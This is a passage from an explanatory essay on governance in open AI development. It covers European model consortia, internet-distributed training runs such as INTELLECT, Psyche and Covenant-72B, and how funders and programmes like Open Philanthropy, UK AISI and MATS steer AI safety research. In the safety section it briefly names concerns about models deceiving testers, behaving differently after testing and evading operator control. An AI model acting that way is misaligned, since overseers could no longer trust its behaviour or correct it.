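Even so, people downloaded the model more than 60,000 times within weeks. Flores-Herr had expected 600 or 700 downloads. Companies may use the first version commercially, but Fraunhofer IAIS offers the later version 0.6 only for non-commercial purposes. This restriction is odd, because the economics ministry funded the project largely to help European businesses.

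### Rivals in the same consortium

Aleph Alpha was a partner in OpenGPT-X and also sold language models. Ali and colleagues included its Pharia model, which had been trained on only seven languages, in their comparison. Pharia scored 58.0 in the six widely spoken languages, slightly below Teuken, and 41.7 across all 21. A company would probably not help a competitor build a product, but it can join a public project whose results everyone may use. According to the release announcement, the technology would give partners a basis for training their own models.

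An interviewee from the National Library of Norway described the same advantage to Linåker and colleagues. The interviewee said that competing organisations had worked together through the library because it was neutral and could not favour one of them, and that shared funding drives such collaborations.

Flores-Herr argues more broadly, in the foreword to Osborne's *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), that competitive models need highly qualified teams and a great deal of computing power, and that Europeans can get both by pooling their resources. Flores-Herr leads a team that depends on such funding, but the point about resources is sound. OpenGPT-X brought together two computing centres and specialists in language, data and hardware whom few European institutes could have hired alone.

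Linåker and colleagues are more cautious, warning that funders' conditions and complicated partnership agreements can easily stifle openness in public research. Outsiders had little part in designing Teuken. Telekom MMS, a German software company that now builds applications with it, came into contact with the team about six months before its release, when training was nearly over.

### OpenEuroLLM: twenty partners and a larger budget

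OpenEuroLLM applies the same approach across Europe. According to the business site Xpert.Digital, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project and Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company owned by the American chip maker AMD, co-leads it. Its 20 partners include Fraunhofer IAIS, Jülich and Aleph Alpha, which had already worked together on OpenGPT-X. The budget is €37.4 million over three years, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The total budget is almost twice that of OpenGPT-X, but averages less than €2 million per partner.

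The partners aim to build a family of open models for all the EU's official languages and some of those spoken in countries that hope to join. Their early releases were mainly preparation for this. In 2025 they and HPLT, a European project that collects and cleans text, published 38 small models, each trained mostly on one language. Researchers can use these models to compare the quality of training data before paying for a large training run.

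Several partners operate supercomputers, but EuroHPC, a body set up by the EU and participating countries, allots much of the time on Europe's largest machines through its own calls. The size of a consortium's model can therefore depend on a decision made outside the consortium, even when the partners have agreed on their work packages. In 2024, for example, EuroHPC gave EuroLingua-GPT, another project involving Fraunhofer IAIS, 8.8 million hours on the H100 processors of MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to the science news service idw. At the speed of SmolLM3's training run, that would allow about 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 30 times what Teuken needed.

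Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted at the launch that such a sprawling consortium could be as focused as a small company. Stasenko pointed to Mistral and LightOn as European teams that own what they build and bear the consequences. LightOn is itself a partner in OpenEuroLLM, so at least one of those teams expected to benefit from joining.

Federation has also not prevented duplication. While OpenGPT-X was making Teuken, an EU-supported group made EuroLLM, which covers the same 24 languages, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center made Salamandra, which covers 35. The main version of each model had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Some competition is useful, and all three groups published their models, but public bodies paid for three similar models when the computing used for all three could have trained a considerably larger one.

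### Apertus: fewer partners and their own computer

In September 2025 Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 and 70 billion weights. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. They left out pages from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even where an archive had copied the pages before the owners objected.

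Training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), 25 times Teuken's total. The Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind it, had begun less than two years earlier.

ETH Zurich, one of the two universities designing the model, also runs the supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative had millions of processor-hours set aside for its work, so its researchers could plan a very large run without waiting for an outside panel to judge an application each year. Fewer institutions had to agree on the data and the architecture, although many researchers from elsewhere in Switzerland contributed.

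Organisation explains only part of the difference. The Swiss supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 recent Nvidia chips, while JUWELS had fewer than 4,000 of an older type. The Swiss team also started after ChatGPT and Llama were released, when researchers knew much better what to build. OpenGPT-X might have produced a larger model with the same machine and starting date, even with ten partners.

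The Fraunhofer interviewee nevertheless recommended the Swiss initiative to Linåker and colleagues as an example of how to bring researchers, computing centres and industry together. OpenGPT-X had all three in one consortium, but its researchers had to ask an outside body for time on a computer that one of their partners ran.

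## Models trained on computers scattered across the internet

OpenGPT-X had to apply to an outside body every year for time on a supercomputer. A project can avoid this by linking processors from many owners over ordinary internet connections. Several groups have trained language models this way since 2024, and some of them say it will take control of AI away from a few large companies. Participants contribute computing time, whereas BigScience's volunteers mostly contributed labour. Contributing computing time doesn't necessarily give participants a say in the design, since a firm that rents out processors doesn't normally choose what its customers train on them.

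### Training apart, then averaging

In a data centre, the processors training a model exchange corrections after every step, over links that can carry 3.2 terabits a second. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, one of the first large models trained over the internet, had links that carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits a second. If they had exchanged corrections after every step, they would have spent nearly all their time waiting for one another.

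Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that communicates 500 times less. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "distributed low-communication". Each round has four steps:

1. Every participant starts from the same weights and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each participant trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. An "inner" optimiser, a version of Adam, makes these changes.
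3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends back only the difference.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared weights, from which everyone starts the next round.

In its simplest form, the update is

Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

θ′ = θ − αΔ

where θ stands for the shared weights, θᵢ for participant i's weights after H steps, k for the number of participants, α for the outer learning rate and θ′ for the new shared weights. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and three participants train it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.53. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and −0.03, and their average is 0.02. If α is 1, the new weight is 0.48, the plain average of the three. If α is 0.65, it is 0.487. The third participant's text pulled the weight up, but the other two outweighed it. Douillard and colleagues got better results with an outer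 optimiser that also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds.

They tested the method with eight participants and a model of 150 million weights. With H at 500, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30. Using that computing for eight times as many steps gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. Changing H had little effect, with perplexity only 2.9% worse at 1,000 than at 50. The model also did about as well when each participant had text on different subjects. Later methods reduce the waiting further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), for example, participants keep training while the differences are being sent.

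Somebody has to choose the architecture, the tokeniser, the training text, H and both learning rates before the first round. Every participant must use the same architecture, because numbers from a model with a wider layer, for example, wouldn't line up with the others and couldn't be averaged with them. In principle the participants could choose these settings together, but in the three best-known projects a company chose them.

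| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 trillion when tested | 1.1 trillion |
| Who could supply processors | Approved providers | Approved providers | Anyone with suitable machines |
| Who wrote the recipe | Prime Intellect and partners | Nous Research | Covenant AI and Mila |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 1, heavily compressed | 30 |
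| Average score on seven tests | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 |

The scores come from tests that Covenant-72B's makers ran on all three models. Meta trained its Llama 2 models in data centres and released them in 2023. On the same tests, the version with 7 billion weights averaged 61.3 and the one with 70 billion averaged 71.3.

### INTELLECT: thirty providers and one recipe

Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on processors provided by 30 companies and individuals, whom it called sponsors. Up to 14 machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, worked at once in five countries. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how each machine trained separately for about 38 minutes, and then they all spent one to seven minutes averaging their results. The machines exchanged results only every 100 steps and rounded each number they sent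 from 32 bits to eight, which together reduced communication by a factor of 400. The processors were busy 83% of the time when the machines were spread across continents, and 96% when all were in the United States.

A provider could leave at any time. A machine that stopped sending signals for six seconds was dropped automatically, and the rest continued. Joining was harder, because every machine had to be on the project's private network. New machines joined every few days, and the others paused for up to an hour while the new one downloaded the current weights.

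Twelve people wrote the INTELLECT-1 report, seven of them at Prime Intellect and the others at Arcee AI, Hugging Face and Together AI. They released the weights, checkpoints, data and training software, so outsiders can study or repeat the work. But the model scored below the smallest Llama 2 model, which had fewer weights and took about 40% more computing to train. The run showed that the method works at this size, but people had little reason to use the model.

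Prime Intellect next applied the idea to reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better because each machine can generate the model's attempts at a task separately. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system in which outsiders' computers produce the attempts and the company's software checks them. Prime Intellect chose the tasks and the rewards, including a reward for answers of a given length, so it still decided what the model learned to do.

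In late 2025 the company went back to a single cluster. It trained INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, on 512 Nvidia H200 processors, starting from a base model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Outside owners of processors had no part in that run. They lost less authority than this suggests, because they had never controlled how the models were trained.

### Psyche: a program in charge of the schedule

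Nous Research, an American company known for its Hermes chat models, built a network called Psyche to train models on computers scattered across the internet. Its optimiser, DisTrO, exchanges information after every training step but compresses it much as a JPEG file compresses a photograph. Each machine converts its proposed changes to the model into wave-like patterns and sends only the strongest ones. In Psyche, it sends only whether each is positive or negative.

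A program on Solana, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain), keeps the list of participants, randomly assigns them text to train on, and moves the training run from one phase to the next. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes training with "no human intermediary". This is accurate for the scheduling, but people at the company still decided what the program would schedule.

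*Democratizing AI* describes Nous Research's choices for Consilience, the network's first large model. Nous used a version of the attention layers from the Chinese company DeepSeek and rejected a mixture of experts. It wanted the model to represent "the entirety of the creative output of humanity", so it chose broad web collections over texts that raise test scores, though it removed some less common languages from one collection. It also planned to release a version without the usual final phase of training on cleaner text, which it thought might limit creativity. These choices were about values as much as engineering, and the owners of the processors did not make them. One of the network's aims, according to the same article, is to produce models that no single entity controls.

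Nous Research screened providers for Psyche's test network and promised open entry later, according to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. Two threads on the company's forum, about Psyche's next run and its future directions, drew no replies. Users may have discussed these topics elsewhere, but they did not settle them on the forum.

Nous Research planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B's makers tested a Consilience checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion, which scored 24.2 on the general knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25. Nous then announced that it was moving "from provability to performance". It would run ablations to find a recipe for later models and post-train a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

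This second job allowed a much better comparison. Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3, with 36 billion weights, once by its usual method and once on 24 Psyche machines in several data centres, and published both versions. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. The two runs used different optimisers, so the distance between the machines probably didn't cause the better results, but it evidently did no harm in post-training.

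Psyche may also eventually spread authority if many research groups start their own training runs on it. Its designers hope these groups will test ideas in parallel and scale up the promising ones on the network. Each group would choose its own architecture and data, but would need to persuade enough owners to lend it processors.

### Covenant-72B: open to strangers

Covenant AI went furthest in admitting outsiders. It trained a model with 72 billion weights on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose users earn a digital currency, TAO, for work on AI. Bittensor is divided into "subnets", and each subnet's owner decides what work to reward. Covenant's team, also known as Templar, ran Subnet 3. Anyone could contribute without permission if they had at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy.

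*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the whole run, a lower bound because a place on the network can change hands. These may not all be independent people, since one owner can hold several identities. On average, 24.4 participants were active and the system used the work of 16.9 of them, out of a maximum of 20. Twenty machines of the minimum size have 160 B200 processors, fewer than half the number of processors that trained SmolLM3, although each B200 is considerably faster.

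Participants trained for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds exchanging results. Of every 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest, using 14 bits for each (12 for its position and two for its value). This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine recorded what it left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes that repeated in the same direction were not lost.

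Covenant AI and researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wrote the recipe. They used an architecture like Llama 3's, Google's Gemma tokeniser and an existing collection of web text. They also changed the recipe twice during the run. When fewer participants turned up than expected, they held the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps, because the model would need more steps to get through the planned text. Later, when the loss stopped improving, they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. Participants affected the schedule by staying away, but the team decided how to respond. Leaving in protest would have had little effect, because the team had set the rewards to attract a few more machines than it needed, and a spare quickly replaced any that left.

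Covenant-72B did well for its size. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for the largest Llama 2 model, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. LLM360 K2, a centrally trained open model with 65 billion weights, averaged 69.3 over the seven tests, almost the same as Covenant-72B. After post-training, which the team did on its own machines, Covenant-72B's chat version followed instructions better than K2's but did worse on school mathematics, scoring 63.9 against K2's 79.0. The models differ in data and training recipe, so these figures can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but they suggest that any effect is small.

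Covenant-72B's rivals were all old by then. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark called it a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. By the formula C = 6ND, training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of what Marin planned for its 535-billion-weight model.

### Paying for a lower loss

A project that admits strangers has to check that they did the work. Some may send random numbers or copy a neighbour's result, and a few may try to damage the model. Checking is difficult because two honest machines rarely produce identical results. They add long lists of numbers in slightly different orders, and the rounding errors build up. Nous Research therefore has several machines repeat the same work and measures how similar their results are. If the required similarity is too high, the system rejects honest participants, but if it is too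 low, an attacker can gradually push the model in some direction. The company calls a practical solution "an open problem".

Covenant's system, Gauntlet, tests whether a contribution improves the model. A program called a validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one participant's update, and measures again:

score = loss before − loss after

It does this for a few participants each round and keeps a running ranking, like a chess rating, so that one lucky batch has little effect. The best-ranked updates go into the average, and their senders earn TAO.

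The validator also checks that participants trained on the text they were given. If, for example, an update lowers the loss by 0.004 on the participant's assigned text but by 0.005 on other text, the participant probably copied someone else or used different data, and receives a negative score. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no single one dominates.

These rules protect the run from cheats, and they also enforce the recipe. A participant in Nairobi who thinks the model should know more Swahili might train on Swahili text. The update may be excellent for Swahili speakers, but the validator measures loss on the web text that Covenant selected, so the update would get a poor score and probably never reach the shared weights. In an open-source project, the same person could at least argue with a maintainer. Whoever chooses the test text and the formula has design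 authority, even without looking at a single update, because they decide in advance what counts as a good contribution and pay people to pursue it.

A broader scoring rule could let participants design more. According to *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the Bittensor newsletter TAO Daily's summary of a team broadcast, participants in the last run had little room to improve on the standard method once they had paid for their processors. Covenant planned to turn more of the system into competitions, with the long-term aim of getting new architectures and training algorithms from them. Participants would then have designed parts of the model, much as entrants do in Marin's speedrun, though Covenant would still have judged the entries. The company left Bittensor before showing whether this would work.

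### What token holders can vote on

Blockchain projects often promise that holders of their currency will govern them. Bittensor once had a limited form of this. Under the rules in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, called the Triumvirate, made proposals, and a Senate approved them by majority. Holders could back a senator but could not make proposals. According to Bittensor's documentation, a seat required more than 2% of all the currency that holders had committed to the network, so there could be at most 49 senators.

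Bittensor's developers have since removed the Senate. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the page that replaced the old rules, "There is no on-chain voting today". The foundation holds the three keys that control upgrades and other privileged operations.

A new system exists as a design. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, describes how it would work:

| Stage | Who takes part | What they can do |
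|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Up to 20 appointed people | Suggest a change |
| First approval | The Triumvirate | Pass it with two votes out of three, or let it lapse after seven days |
| Review | At most 32 people: the 16 largest eligible holders and the owners of 16 leading subnets | Cancel it if at least 51% vote against |

The reviewers could only block changes, not initiate them. If all 32 seats had different holders, a change would take effect unless 17 of them objected within a day or two, which makes this a very fast form of lazy consensus. Seats would go to those with the most currency or the most valuable subnets, and small holders would have no direct vote.

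Both the old votes and the planned ones concern the network's software. A holder could not have used them to add Swahili to Covenant-72B or change the value of H. Lidin and colleagues describe each change to the recipe as the team's decision and mention no vote.

Holders have more influence through trading. Each subnet has its own token, and the network's payments to a subnet depend on how much people buy and sell that token. Buying it directs money towards the subnet's project, and selling it takes money away. Trading works like a continuous vote on research direction, in which people with more money have more votes and nobody has to explain their choice.

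### The break between Covenant and Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, said the network's promise of having no single controller "is a lie". *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, quotes Dare's accusation that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and made changes "without process and without consensus". Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant in four ways. Steeves responded to all four accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

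| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant's subnets | He had no power to do that. He sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running, and this affected payments as any sale would |
| He took away the team's control of its chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and later restored the ability |
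| He withdrew support for its infrastructure | He was not sure what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he had a right to trade |

Both men agree that Steeves sold tokens and interfered in the chat channels, but they disagree about the scale and the motive. Steeves may well have used no special privilege to reduce Covenant's payments, since Bittensor's rules allow a large investor to do that without one.

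Steeves did not answer the wider charge about the Triumvirate. Bittensor's own documentation confirms part of it, that three foundation keys control the network and token holders have no vote. It doesn't show Dare's main point, that Steeves directs the people who hold the keys.

TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. Dare was not a neutral witness either, since BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain services, reports that Dare sold off holdings within hours of the announcement. Some Bittensor users complained that Covenant had left without telling its community. Covenant had objected to one man's control of the network, but it decided to leave without consulting the people whose processors had trained its model.

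Steeves responded by proposing that a subnet's ownership depend on how long its team committed to keeping its tokens, so that investors would see a departure coming and could move their support to another team. Within two weeks, people on Subnet 3 were planning, without Covenant, to train a model with a trillion weights. Covenant said it would continue its work elsewhere. Either group can build on Covenant-72B, because Covenant released its checkpoints under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. To train a successor, each group still has to attract processor owners, who can choose which group to join.

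## Open AI safety research: who chooses the questions

People who contributed processors to the internet training runs could choose which model to help train, but a company had already designed it. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, don't all work on one product. Many work in small non-profits, university groups or temporary teams and publish what they find. Nobody can order them all to drop one question and study another. But they need salaries, colleagues, software and models to experiment on, and the people who supply these strongly influence what they study.

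### Two funders and their lists

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the field's largest donor. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly three quarters of the total for the funders it covers, which don't include governments. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. The figures are partly guesses, may count some money twice and aren't limited to research, but correcting for this is unlikely to change which funder is largest.

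In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. Stars marked the organisation's favourite topics, and daggers marked those for which it would "have a high bar". It encouraged applicants considering several topics to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

| Group of topics | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
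|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing models | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deceiving testers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding models from the inside | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from general principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three topics marked with a dagger were new kinds of model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on what the risks are, and entirely new plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. A researcher who thought the field was asking the wrong questions would probably have proposed work on one of these topics, and so would have had to meet the high bar.

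Open Philanthropy wrote the list of 21 research areas in consultation with its technical advisers, and admitted that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew. Applicants first sent 300 words. Staff then invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal and aimed to decide within about two months, on grants mostly between $50,000 and $5 million. The same organisation chose both the topics and which applicants to fund. It would fund work outside the 21 areas, but gave priority to work within them.

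Coefficient Giving makes some grants through published calls, but most start with its staff's own research rather than an application, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its programme officers also supervise fellows in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists drafting a section of a future call among the fellows' possible tasks. A fellow would review the literature, ask many outside experts for their views and follow a mentor's guidance.

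Funders can also change direction after people have applied. In February 2026, after the deadline for a call on AI for forecasting, Coefficient Giving decided to wind down the fund that supported the call. It says in its *Request for Proposals* that it will still assess the proposals but expects to fund fewer than it had announced. Ai2's researchers had faced a similar risk from their main donor, but they at least had an institute to negotiate for them.

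The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used a similar procedure with a different list. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 parts, most of them named after academic fields or methods:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity
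- economics and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
- the design of benchmarks
- post-training
- AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried

UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the safety community underrates. It also admits that some parts are more detailed because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them. Outsiders helped write at least one part. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, including Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research.

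The selection had more stages than Open Philanthropy's. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with an assigned "research sponsor", and a panel that did not include that sponsor then judged the result. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so a project had to satisfy the panel and then appeal to a funder. Winners normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, which makes it hard to switch to a better plan halfway through.

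UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026, reports that its alignment research fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Of these, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won funding, or about 7% of applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so about a fifth of the money came from a company whose models safety researchers study. OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the list of topics, because UK AISI published it about six months before announcing OpenAI's support. OpenAI may have influenced which proposals won, but UK AISI doesn't report how individual funders scored them.

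Researchers who missed the first round were told to expect another in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Two ways into the field

Training programmes influence which questions people study later, because a newcomer's first project often leads to a first job. AI Safety Camp and MATS both bring newcomers together with experienced researchers, but different people choose the topics in each programme.

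AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme. Anyone with some research experience can propose a project, and a year of a PhD is enough. The camp guarantees a call with an organiser to everyone who submits a proposal on time, and judges proposals only after applicants have had a chance to respond to feedback. People whose proposals are accepted then read the applications to join their team and choose its members. For the tenth camp, in 2025, 405 people applied to work on 32 projects.

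The organisers' own priorities matter less at AI Safety Camp than in most programmes. They may accept a proposal they don't yet consider a priority if the argument for it makes sense and its leader will put in the time, but they refuse work that would mainly make AI more capable. Projects include technical research, legal work and campaigns to slow AI development, and the 2026 list also had a plan for a YouTube channel of short videos.

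MATS starts with established researchers, in what it has described as a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, the advisers rate would-be mentors, and the mentors choose among applicants, then called scholars. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS had room for about 80. Staff listed around 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 accepted. The advisers rated the would-be mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

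| Research track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| How agents behave and cooperate | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Interpretability attracted the most would-be mentors, but only 29% of them got in, compared with 61% for oversight and control. Six of the 12 advisers worked on control or on attacking models and six on some form of interpretability, so the make-up of the panel doesn't explain this gap by itself. The advisers may have found the other applicants stronger, or thought that interpretability already had enough people. Either way, the 12 part-time advisers and the MATS staff changed the balance of subjects that 77 newcomers would work on.

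Scholars can still choose a project, but within their mentor's subject. In one group run by UK AISI staff, they pick from predefined directions, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*. Applicants also rank the groups they would like to join, and MATS uses both sides' rankings to match them.

MATS at first kept its advisers' names secret so that they could be frank. A reader of its account objected that outsiders couldn't judge the panel from statistics alone, and that names would let them hold someone responsible. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisers, including Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. The other two asked to stay anonymous.

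The programmes' funding differs enormously. MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, plus housing and meals. AI Safety Camp raised $103,000 in the year before its appeal for the eleventh camp, less than the stipends and computing for three MATS fellows. That appeal set a top goal of $300,000 and raised $45,115 on the funding site Manifund, according to the camp's page there. When the camp invited project leaders, it could not offer participants stipends, which in practice restricts it to people who can work unpaid.

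The camp's breadth may be part of the reason. Somebody told the organisers that its scope looked too wide and asked whether donors could fund only the technical research or only the advocacy. The organisers replied that they spent more than half their time on logistics for everyone, and that separate budgets could cause conflict inside the camp. AI Safety Camp kept its project leaders' freedom but lost some donations. For the twelfth camp, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, agreed to match other donations up to a limit.

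### Who may change the shared tests

Safety researchers, like the people who use EleutherAI's Harness, depend on shared software to test models. UK AISI published its own, Inspect, in May 2024. Researchers use Inspect to give a model a series of tasks, let the model use tools in a sealed-off environment, and score the results. METR and Apollo Research, which test the leading companies' models, build on Inspect.

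A few people do most of the work on Inspect. ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts up to September 2025. Three accounts had opened 1,000 of them, and two of those belong to Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. The site lists two maintainers for the released package, which had almost two million downloads a month. UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, and more than 240 people have contributed code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

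Outsiders can still get what they want by asking. When Apollo Research gave up its own software for Inspect, it praised Allaire's team in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* for often answering complex questions within hours and having many new features ready by the next morning. A well-known tester with a clear request has a good chance of similar service. It has no vote, but it could fork the software if the service got worse.

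The tests themselves are in a separate collection, Inspect Evals, which different people run. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, used to maintain it under contract to UK AISI, as Jay, its head of technology and standards, explained in a forum comment. Generality Labs, another London non-profit, maintains it now. The maintainers gave priority to tests from major AI companies, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, they generally refuse a test that one person has designed and nobody else has published or adopted. This protects users from bad tests, but a newcomer with an unusual idea of what to measure has to convince somebody else first.

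In May 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. The collection had passed 120 tests, and changing software that one test relied on could break another. Authors now keep their tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to them. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* sets only four technical requirements for a listing, and the maintainers publish most quality checks as information for users rather than using them to reject tests. They may introduce minimum standards later, but for now authors decide what their tests measure, and users decide whether to trust them.

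Changing the older tests has become harder. As of the release described in Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the maintainers accept pull requests only from people they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload test records that show the problem. Authority has therefore become more dispersed for new tests and more concentrated for the established ones, which more researchers use.

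MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, settled similar questions in working groups. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades how a chatbot responds to dangerous or improper requests. The working group's early co-chairs included Peter Mattson of Google and Percy Liang, who later started Marin. In April 2024 the group published a trial version that listed 13 categories of hazard and had tests for seven of them. The full version, published in December 2024, covered 12 categories, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, defamation, privacy and bad medical advice.

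The group also had to decide how safe a system should be, and it mostly set the grades by comparison with other models. A system gets a "good" grade if it gives about as many unacceptable answers as a reference drawn from existing open-weight models, and "very good" if it gives fewer than half as many. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, of one unacceptable answer in a thousand. Some companies in the working group had products that the benchmark could grade. They had useful knowledge of how chatbots fail, and an interest in a standard that good commercial products could meet.

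AILuminate's first full version tests models on one request and one answer at a time. It can't detect a model that behaves well under testing and badly afterwards, or an agent that evades its operators' control over several hours, both among the main worries in Open Philanthropy's call. The consortium was writing a standard that companies could apply to products already on sale, while the funder wanted research on future systems. Both call their subject safety, so a company can earn a high AILuminate grade while researchers know little about how its models perform on the risks Open Philanthropy described.

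### Studying the model that comes with tools

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, so they can't do this with the strongest closed models without the developer's help. Among open-weight models, they tend to prefer ones where someone has already done the expensive preparation.

Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 with Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can recognise, such as a mention of a city or an error in computer code. Google DeepMind covered every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights, and used about 15% as much computing as it had taken to train the larger of the two. By the formula C = 6ND, with 8 trillion tokens of training text, that comes to

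0.15 × 6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

or about 72,000 hours on an H100 processor at the speed of SmolLM3's training run. If an hour costs $2, the bill is about $144,000, six times the computing allowance of a MATS fellow. A fellow with a few months to finish a project can download Gemma Scope and start on the first day. A fellow who prefers another model may spend much of that time, and all of the allowance, building tools for a small part of it.

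What a developer releases affects which questions researchers can easily study, as well as which model they use. Google has not published Gemma's training data, so researchers can study the finished model's features but can't easily trace a feature back to the texts that produced it. EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's Olmo are better suited to that work because their training data is public.

Open Philanthropy's call gives some evidence of how far such resources had already shaped the field. It described sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied way of finding features, and Open Philanthropy wanted its grants to encourage other methods. It also asked anyone who proposed a new kind of model to build one on at least the scale of Pythia. The funder could pay people to try other methods, but Google DeepMind had made it much cheaper to keep working with sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Google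 DeepMind published a second set of tools, for its newer Gemma 3 models.

### Whether a few people narrow the field

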